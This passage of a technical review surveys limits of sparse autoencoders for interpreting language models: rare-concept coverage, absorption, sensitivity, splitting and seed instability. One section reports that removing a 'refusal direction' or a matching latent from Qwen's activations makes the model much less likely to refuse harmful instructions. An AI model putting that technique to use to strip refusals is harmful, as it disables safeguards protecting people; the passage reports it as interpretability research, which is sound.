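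The choice of concepts is a larger difficulty. A word search can count mentions of zinc, but it can't count sarcasm or attempts to mislead, because writers seldom name these while doing them. The tester doesn't know $f$ for such concepts, so can't apply the curve to them even if it holds. It may not hold, because a single-word noun looks much the same wherever it occurs, while an abstract concept can take a different form in every subject.

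In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models detect one abstract concept, the answerability of a question. They found that latents which detected it in one domain transferred inconsistently to others. An abstract concept can thus be present in the dictionary for one kind of text and missing for another, and a single value of $c(f)$ does not capture this difference.

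A combination of latents may also represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Such combinations help less in discovery than in probing, because the investigator sees two familiar descriptions and has to realise that their overlap is the concept.

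### The model's training data or the SAE's

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text much like Claude 3 Sonnet's own training text. Concepts that were rare in one were therefore rare in the other, and they could not tell whether the misses came from the SAEs' training or the model's. If the model represents rare concepts only weakly, the curve partly reflects the model, and a better SAE would not find much more. If the misses come from the SAEs' training, the model has features for these concepts that the SAEs leave out.

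There is evidence that a concept's frequency affects how the model itself represents it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they tried to approximate the model's computation with a linear map from its internal representation of the subject ("France") to that of the object ("Paris"). They tested the map by using it to edit the subject's representation and measuring how often this changed the model's answer to the intended one. They also counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text, which was about 2 trillion tokens for one family of models.

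The more often the pairs in a relation appeared together, the better the linear map worked, with a correlation of 0.82. Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, whose training could be followed, it made no difference how early the model reached that number. Some relations below these thresholds also had good linear maps.

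These thresholds are low compared with the frequencies at which concepts get latents. A pair that appears 1,000 times in 2 trillion tokens appears once per 2 billion, while the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has a 50% chance of containing a latent for a concept that appears about once per 12 million. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and a map for a whole relation draws on many pairs. Still, it suggests that many things models represent linearly are too rare to get latents in the dictionaries.

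A more direct test keeps the model fixed and changes only the SAE's training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports such a test on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open model. One SAE was trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other on real conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. The target was the "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction makes the model much less likely to refuse.

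One latent from the chat SAE approximated the refusal direction as well as about 32 latents from the Pile SAE. Removing that latent's direction also reduced the model's refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction did. The closest latent in the Pile SAE seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, including single words like "bomb". Both SAEs worked on the same model, so the model's training can't explain the difference between them.

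The experimenters then trained two more SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. The one trained with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE trained on the chat model. For this concept, the SAE's training text mattered more than the model version.

Refusal is a behaviour, so the result also extends the effect of frequency beyond nouns. However, it comes from one small model and a single SAE per dataset, and it compares two kinds of text rather than measuring coverage across a range of frequencies. It doesn't show whether behaviours reach the halfway point at the same frequency as fruits and vegetables.

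### Wider dictionaries

On Claude 3 Sonnet, widening the dictionary did add rarer concepts, including a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that this should happen under certain conditions. They assume that the model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, that only a few are active at once, and that no two always occur together. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of feature $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. A well-trained dictionary with $m$ latents then has a latent for every feature with

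$$p_i \ge C\, T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the guarantee reaches rarer features.

The guarantee is weak. If the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of features it covers grows only as the square root of the SAE's width, so doubling that number takes four times as many latents. In simulations with known features, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also requires the SAE to use exactly as many latents per input as the model uses features, a number nobody knows for a real model.

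They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger one. In the larger dictionaries, latents that fired often were more likely to have such matches. But this result concerns concepts the dictionary had already found, because they measured frequency by how often each latent fired.

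One test against outside labels used word prefixes, the countries and continents of 69,182 towns and cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each category, the single latent that best identified it was scored on held-out examples. Average scores were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every biological level from kingdom to genus. The wider dictionaries also used more latents per text, so width was not the only difference.

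No dictionary could reliably identify a city's continent from the city's name alone. A latent for the continent became reliable only when Peng, Kleinberg and Garg embedded the question "what continent is [city] in". They could do this because they already knew which concept they were looking for, unlike someone searching for unknown concepts.

Michaud and colleagues describe how widening an SAE could add few new features. Some features may be curves, such as circles, rather than single directions. An SAE can keep lowering its loss on a circle by assigning more latents to it, each firing on a shorter arc. If the circle is common enough and the gains diminish slowly enough, this lowers the loss more than using those latents for rare features. In a simulation with one such curve, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

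They don't know whether this happens in real models. When their artificial features also varied in strength, as real ones may, SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra latents, which makes the problem less likely. The curve from Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't settle it. In their model, the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a curved feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The formulas imply that the rarest feature to get a latent has a frequency of about

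$$f^* \propto N^{-(1+\min(\alpha,\beta))}.$$

Waste occurs when $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. The observed rule of roughly $1/N$ implies that the smaller of the two is close to zero, but it doesn't show which one is smaller.

### Dictionaries for one domain

The refusal experiment suggests that an SAE can capture rare concepts with fewer latents if it is trained on text where they are less rare. Suppose a drug side effect appears once per billion tokens of general text but once per million tokens of medical text. If the $1/N$ rule depends only on the SAE's training data, an SAE trained on general text would need about a billion alive latents to have an even chance of including the side effect, while one trained on medical text would need about a million.

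Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried this with physics. They started with a 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma-2b and a 9,200-token sample of physics writing. They searched a large web corpus for similar passages, collected 13.9 million tokens, and trained the SAE further on those. For comparison, they trained the same SAE further on the whole corpus.

To measure coverage, they listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly pushes the model to produce, and counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered a clearly larger share of the rare tokens, many of which are physics terms. This is weaker evidence than finding a latent that detects a concept, since a latent can promote a word without firing reliably where the concept occurs.

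They also tested a practical use on a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. Every professor in its training data was male and every nurse was female, so it had learned to rely on gender. Removing gender-related latents with specialised dictionaries raised accuracy by 12.5% for the group the classifier did worst on. This result is useful, but gender was a known concept and not a rare one.

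Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss itself. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so an SAE can do well while failing on a few unusual examples. Their alternative gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,t L_i}\Big)$$

$L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ of $n$. When $t$ is near zero, the formula gives the ordinary average loss, and when $t$ is large, it approaches the largest loss. They report that a large $t$ improves the detection of rare concepts but somewhat reduces precision. An investigator who only wants leads might accept the lower precision.

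In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 195,000 clinical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens) and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width on two Gemma 2 models. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the activations, regardless of how many latents were active at once. Some had latents for specific conditions, such as infectious mononucleosis. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. Their reconstruction scores don't establish that, because a rare disease contributes very little to the variance in activations across medical text as a whole. One could test the claim by taking a list of diseases with known frequencies and counting how many have a latent.

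Specialising an SAE in one domain without changing its width makes it worse at reconstructing data from other domains. In the Qwen experiment, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance on chat data and the Pile SAE explained 75%. On the Pile, the chat SAE explained 74% and the Pile SAE 81%. Choosing a domain improves an investigator's chance of finding rare concepts inside it but lowers the chance of finding those outside.

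## Latents that miss cases: absorption and low sensitivity

A dictionary can have a latent for a concept and still miss many of the texts that contain the concept. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the concept's true cases on which it fires. Investigators usually interpret a latent by reading only passages on which it fires, so they don't see the cases it misses.

Absorption causes some of these gaps. A general latent does not fire on cases where a more specific latent fires and already includes the general latent's direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and traced it to the pressure for sparsity.

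### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The first is present whenever the second is. A person would want a latent for each, with both firing on "short". But an SAE can activate fewer latents by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and keeping the "starts with S" latent off for that word.

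Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the loss. Let $g$ be the direction of the general feature and $s$ the direction of the specific one, both of length 1 and at right angles. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measure how far absorption has gone. The two latents then have these encoder and decoder directions:

$$e_1 = g - \delta s, \quad d_1 = g, \qquad\qquad e_2 = s, \quad d_2 = s + \delta g$$

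If only the general feature is present, the activation is $g$. The first latent fires with strength 1 and rebuilds it exactly. If both features are present, the activation is $g + s$, and the latents fire with strengths $1-\delta$ and $1$. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s,$$

which is perfect for every value of $\delta$. The average activity of the two latents is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{general only}}.$$

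This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises and is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent never activates when the specific feature is present.

The loss given earlier multiplies each latent's activity by the length of its direction, but the proof omits this weighting. With the weighting, the sparsity penalty for an input with both features falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ instead of to 1, so absorption still lowers the loss. More thorough training on the same loss would not remove absorption.

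Chanin and colleagues checked the result in a toy model with four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present 25% of the time, and each of the other three 5%. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each and recovered all four perfectly.

They then allowed feature 1 to occur only together with feature 0, changing nothing else. The latent for feature 0 kept the right direction but now fired only when feature 1 was absent. The latent for feature 1 now pointed along the sum of both features' directions. The latents for features 2 and 3, which were still independent, did not change. Feature 1 accompanied a fifth of feature 0's occurrences, so the latent for feature 0 had a sensitivity of 80%, but every text on which it fired would have supported the description "feature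 0".

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied a little, its latent still fired on inputs with both features, but at 0.22 instead of 1. If feature 0 was weaker than usual, at 0.75, the latent did not fire. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty. That design limits the number of active latents, so absorption lets the SAE use another latent to reduce its error elsewhere.

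### The latent that skips "short"

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used first letters, because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. They gave Gemma-2-2B a prompt with examples of words and their first letters, followed by a new word. They then passed the activation at that word through Gemma Scope SAEs.

One SAE from layer 3 has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", although a linear probe detects the letter there and the model can spell the word. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of that direction as the main latent would have.

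To test whether that overlap affects the model's output, Chanin and colleagues ablated each active latent in turn, setting it to zero, and measured how much the model's score for the letter S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, and no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's direction and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. So the model was getting the first letter from the "starts with S" component that the "short" latent had absorbed.

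### Measuring the absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a measurement that they could repeat for every letter and every SAE:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. They start with the best single latent and add another whenever it raises the F1 score of a sparse probe by more than 0.03. This keeps them from counting a letter as absorbed when it has merely split into, say, upper-case and lower-case latents.
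2. Collect the words on which all the main latents are silent but a linear probe on the full activation gives the right letter.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words counted as absorbed}}{\text{words the linear probe classifies correctly}}$$

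They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and say that any minimum lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well. The rate is probably too low regardless, because it leaves out words on which several latents share the absorbed direction and words on which the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to the position where it will answer, so ablating anything at the word has no effect.

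Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets they trained on Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0. Raising L0 only partly helps, because latents in high-L0 SAEs missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at any layer and allows for partial and shared absorption. For each word, let $M$ be the amount of the letter's direction that the main latents add to the reconstruction, and $A$ the amount that other latents add. If the main latents supply less of the direction than the activation contains, the word's score is

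$$\frac{A}{A + M}.$$

Otherwise it is zero. The SAE's score is the average over all words that the linear probe classifies correctly. In the toy case where the general latent fired at 0.22, this score would be about 0.78, but the case would not count towards the original rate because the latent still fired. The new score may overstate absorption, because Karvonen and colleagues set its minimum thresholds so low that any other latent with a slight overlap with the letter's direction counts as absorbing it.

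A third method, in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, depends only on which latents fire. It counts a word as absorbed when a latent for part of the letter's vocabulary fires and none of the main latents do. In one case, this happened on 35% of a letter's tokens. The method doesn't test whether the narrower latent carries the letter's direction, but it finds a similar pattern of gaps without ablation.

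### Matryoshka SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs at widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption grew worse with width in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed these partly to prevent absorption. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, using a larger group of latents each time:

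$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_{m}\|^2 + \text{an auxiliary term}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. In the main experiment, the groups contained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. If the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one, the first group has to reconstruct "short" without the "short" latent. That reconstruction gets worse if the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire.

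On Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. But the Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%), and it took about 50% longer to train.

The protection depends on which group each latent belongs to. If a general latent and a specific one are both in the last group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, so absorption still reduces the number of active latents. The last group adds 34,816 latents, more than half of the dictionary. Latents for unknown concepts may often be in it, since the early groups tend to learn features that matter for many inputs. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the group sizes at random for each batch, but fixed sizes did slightly better on their tests. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)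 adds that nested training does not guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in every training run.

### Latents that skip texts like their own examples

The absorption measures can only check latents whose concepts someone has labelled. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided this requirement in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages on which it fires and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. They did not give the language model a description of the latent, because automatic descriptions were sometimes too general and led to passages that lacked what the latent responds to.

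The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Most of the latents measured scored well. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model could predict from a description where they fire, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages they seemed to cover, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Across all the latents measured, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

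A low score could also mean that the language model had written poor imitations. To check this, human judges compared passages with a latent's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages on which the latent had failed to fire as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real passages on which it had fired. The sample was small, but these ratings suggest that poor imitations are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

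Average sensitivity fell with width, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents fire. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven SAEBench designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs absorb few first letters at any width, so absorption probably doesn't fully explain their decline.

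These averages cover only the latents that passed two filters. A latent had to fire often enough to yield 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or about one per 130,000, and it had to keep firing on at least 90% of its examples after Tian and colleagues shortened them to brief passages. The filters excluded 51% of latents in the SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. Of the 10,000 latents they sampled for the main test, 2,061 remained. Dictionaries can have latents for concepts much rarer than the first filter allows, so the sensitivity of the rarest latents, which may represent many unknown concepts, is unmeasured.

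The method also understates absorption. A language model given 15 passages about various S-words will write more passages about S-words, but few of them will contain "short". A latent that misses a few such words could therefore still score close to 1. The score measures how reliably a latent responds to texts like its own examples, and those examples may cover only part of the concept a reader has in mind.

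### TopK dictionaries under paraphrase

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and used GPT-4o to paraphrase web texts. People checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning.

Latents that fire on more than half of all activations were hardly affected. Huang and colleagues call latents that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations rare. The sensitivity of these rare latents was 0.650 in an SAE with 3,072 latents and $K = 32$, and 0.585 in one with 12,288 latents and $K = 128$. To separate the effects of width and $K$, they trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $K$.

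| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ of 32, 64 and 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Width made little difference, while a higher $K$ lowered the sensitivity of rare latents. This is because a latent that barely makes the top $K$ can drop out when rewording shifts the scores slightly. Of the eighth of active latents closest to the cut-off, 94% stopped firing on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of the eighth furthest above it.

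Tian and colleagues found the opposite: sensitivity fell as width grew and rose with L0. The two studies chose their cases differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues started mostly from passages on which a latent fires strongly, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every firing, however weak, and a larger $K$ includes more weak ones. If so, an investigator can rely more on strong firing than on whether a latent fires at all.

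The paraphrase figures are a poor guide to how often latents miss concepts. Some latents respond to particular words and should stop firing when the words change, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether the lost latents stood for concepts a person would recognise. They also trained the SAEs on single tokens but tested them on activations averaged over a whole text, which is unfamiliar input. Their "rare" latents are common by the standards of the previous section, since a rate of 0.5% means firing on one token in 200. About three-quarters of the live latents in their largest SAE fire less often than that, and the averages leave them out.

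They also tried to raise sensitivity by adding a loss term that keeps a text's active latents above the cut-off on its paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no drop in reconstruction quality. It made no real difference on the larger model Gemma-2-9B.

### Beyond first letters

The derivation of absorption requires only that one feature imply another, so it isn't specific to spelling. Such pairs are common. Karvonen and colleagues give the examples of pigs, which are mammals, and India, which is in Asia. Bussmann and colleagues found a case of absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a latent for that name fired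 instead.

The implication need not be perfect. Suppose that the specific feature sometimes occurs without the general one, with probability $p_{\text{specific only}}$. An SAE with absorption then wrongly adds $\delta g$ to the reconstruction in those cases, at a cost of $\delta^2$. Balancing this cost against the saving in activity, for the pair of latents in the derivation, gives

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{both}}}{2\, p_{\text{specific only}}},$$

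up to a maximum of 1. Absorption is complete when exceptions are rare or the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ is high, and partial otherwise. When Chanin and colleagues let feature 1 occur alone 5% of the time, the latent for feature 0 still fired on inputs with both features, but at about two-thirds of its usual strength. A concept such as evasiveness could lose some of its cases to a latent for political interviews in this way, even though not every political interview is evasive.

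First letters may be an extreme case, though, because a word always determines its first letter, and each letter covers thousands of words, many common enough to have their own latent. An abstract concept may have far fewer special cases that a dictionary represents separately. The rate of 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs is therefore a poor estimate for concepts in general.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) argues that true hierarchies among latents are uncommon. It examined several thousand links in which one latent's activity predicts another's, and called a link taxonomic if the two latents shared at least half of their eight top tokens. Only 0.4% of the links in one group and 4.8% in another qualified. But absorption could keep this count low, because a general latent that never fires alongside the specific one no longer shows a link to it. Comparing top tokens would also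 miss a hierarchy between abstract concepts, whose examples may share few words.

When absorption occurs, the general latent is most likely to miss the concept's most common special cases. A special case can take over the general direction only if it has its own latent, and common things get latents first. Widening the dictionary makes room for rarer concepts, as the previous section described, but it also creates more specific latents, which can stop the general ones from firing on some cases.

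### When missed cases hide a concept

How much a missed case matters depends on which cases show the effect of interest. Suppose an investigator has 10,000 headlines and wants to know what makes them popular. A concept the investigator hasn't thought of is present in 1,000 of them. The dictionary has a latent for this concept, which fires on 700 of the 1,000 and on no other headline. An ordinary headline has a 40% chance of being popular, and the concept raises that to 60% wherever it has an effect.

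The investigator sees only the latent, and compares the popularity of the headlines on which it fires with that of the rest. The table shows both the resulting gap and the gap that correct labels for the concept would give.

| Where the effect lies | Gap with correct labels | Gap with the latent |
|---|---|---|
| In all 1,000 headlines | 20 points | 19.4 points |
| Only in the 700 on which the latent fires | 14 points | 20 points |
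| Only in the 300 that it misses | 6 points | −0.6 points |

If the effect is present in all 1,000 headlines, the latent reveals it almost as clearly as perfect labels would. The 300 missed headlines end up in the comparison group, but they make up only 3% of it. Low sensitivity mainly means that the investigator needs more data, by a factor of roughly 1/sensitivity, which is 1.4 times as many headlines at a sensitivity of 0.7 and five times as many at 0.2. If the concept is rare, there may not be enough data.

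If the effect lies only in the 700, the investigator can still find the concept through the latent but will overestimate its importance. Relabelling the headlines would correct this. If the effect lies only in the 300, the latent's gap is −0.6 points, well within the chance variation of about 2 points, so the investigator has no reason to look at this latent again.

Absorption makes it more plausible that an effect would be confined to the cases a latent misses, because those cases have something in common. If latents missed cases at random, such an effect would be an odd coincidence. For example, all 300 headlines might be about one celebrity who has their own latent, and the concept might matter only in stories about that person. The celebrity's latent would then show the effect, but the investigator would read its description and attribute the effect to the person's fame.

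The missed headlines might instead be split among 30 specific latents, ten to each. An estimate from ten headlines is uncertain by about 15 points, so a 20-point effect would be hard to tell from chance for any one latent. The activations would still contain the concept and the reconstruction would still be accurate, but no single latent would identify the concept.

The same pattern matters when an investigator treats a latent's failure to activate as evidence that a concept is absent. If the latent missed 30% of cases at random, it would miss ten out of ten texts containing the concept only about six times in a million. But if all ten texts are of a kind that another latent has absorbed, it will miss every one, and adding more texts of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.

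## Concepts split across several latents

Splitting occurs when a dictionary spreads one concept over several latents. Templeton and colleagues found a single latent for San Francisco in the smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has about 1 million latents. In its place, they found two latents in the 4-million-latent dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the largest. After a split there may be no general latent, whereas absorption leaves one that misses some cases.

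The earthquake latents, by contrast, have no counterpart in the smallest dictionary, so extra latents can represent either new concepts or finer divisions of old ones. A researcher can check which has happened using a labelled list of concepts, but must rely on the dictionaries alone when the concepts are unlabelled.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) check whether a latent from a larger SAE supplies information that a smaller SAE lacks. They add the latent's contribution to the smaller SAE's reconstruction and measure the change in error. If the error falls, the latent supplies new information, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now counts it twice.

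Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so they sort latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, a latent usually lowered the error if its closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity below 0.7.

Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 fires on the phrase "make sure". When it fires, the smaller SAE's average error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE had therefore lost information about the phrase. Since the larger SAE has 768 extra latents, most of the added capacity in this pair seems to have gone to new information rather than to splitting concepts. However, both SAEs are tiny, and the balance may differ in large ones.

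Some latents in the larger SAEs resemble several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire on each input. With nine, it can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and only one has to fire. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement, which spreads "blue" over three latents.

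To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE split the Albert Einstein latent into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

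### General latents that return

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that splitting is a stage that dictionaries pass through as they grow. Suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with only one latent for these features will use it for pets in general. With two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general latent disappears. With three, it can have a latent for each feature.

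They found this pattern in SAEs for one of their embedding models, using texts that begin with the letter "a". The table shows how often the main "a" latent fired on three groups of these texts.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when they let the narrower dictionaries use as many latents per text as the widest ones. An overly tight limit on active latents may therefore cause more splitting than width does. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest the same explanation for the San Francisco latents, and predict that a dictionary with a weaker sparsity penalty would separate out what those latents share. Nobody has tested that prediction on Claude 3 Sonnet.

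### The wrong number of active latents

Too tight a limit also mixes other concepts into latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a toy model with five features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they lowered the L0 to 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature's direction, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the first feature instead tended not to occur with the others, their latents took on a negative amount of its direction. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could similarly take on a small negative amount of the direction for Harry Potter.

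Reconstruction error doesn't reveal that an SAE's latents mix features. In a larger toy model with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73. An SAE with the true features and the same L0 limit had an error of 4.88, so anyone choosing by reconstruction error would pick the wrong SAE. Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent.

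In Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, sparse probes worked best on SAEs with an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so some of their failures on known concepts may come from this setting. Investigators without labels can compare the average similarity between a dictionary's latents at different values of L0. In the toy models, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it was almost flat over a wide range, so the comparison is better for ruling out very low values than for finding the best one.

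A latent that mixes concepts can mislead a search even when its description is reasonable. For example, a latent that mostly represents French poetry might correlate with an outcome only because of a smaller component that represents another concept. An investigator who labeled texts for French poetry would find no effect, stop investigating the latent and miss the other concept's link to the outcome.

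### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

A "seed" determines the random numbers from which SAE training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two latents had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both their encoder and decoder directions. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,072 each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

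Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some of these had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given its description could distinguish texts on which it fired from other texts 87% of the time. The latent matched to it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. An investigator who trained only that other SAE might have had no latent for this concept.

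Match rates also depend on how long training lasts. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter threshold of 0.9 and found that overlap between seeds rose with training, reaching about 20% after 200 million activations. SAEs trained repeatedly on a sample of 12,288 activations had almost no overlap. But Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion tokens, so short training is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement they found.

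Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared only their decoder directions to see which latents reappeared. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. These unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. With longer training, the unstable share fell to about 8% and levelled off.

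The unstable latents of different SAEs nevertheless lay in much the same part of the activation space. The SAEs seem to divide this shared region differently, so each could preserve information about a concept there without having a latent for it. An investigator can't use this to locate the concept, because the region has about 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole space.

### Raising agreement between dictionaries

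Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that much of the disagreement is avoidable. With the training settings that gave the most agreement between seeds, matched latents in TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.80. This is compatible with the results of Paulo and Belrose, who counted latents above a threshold, studied another part of the model and used wider SAEs. Similarity averaged 0.96 for latents that fired more than about 27,000 times per million tokens, but only 0.51 for those that fired fewer than 2.4 times. If unknown concepts tend to be rare, agreement is weakest for the latents needed to discover them.

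However, disagreement between two dictionaries doesn't prove that either is wrong. In a simulation with 80 true features and 160 latents, each SAE's best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but latents matched between different SAEs averaged only 0.77. When there are more latents than true features, several latents can match the same feature well, and each SAE may learn different ones.

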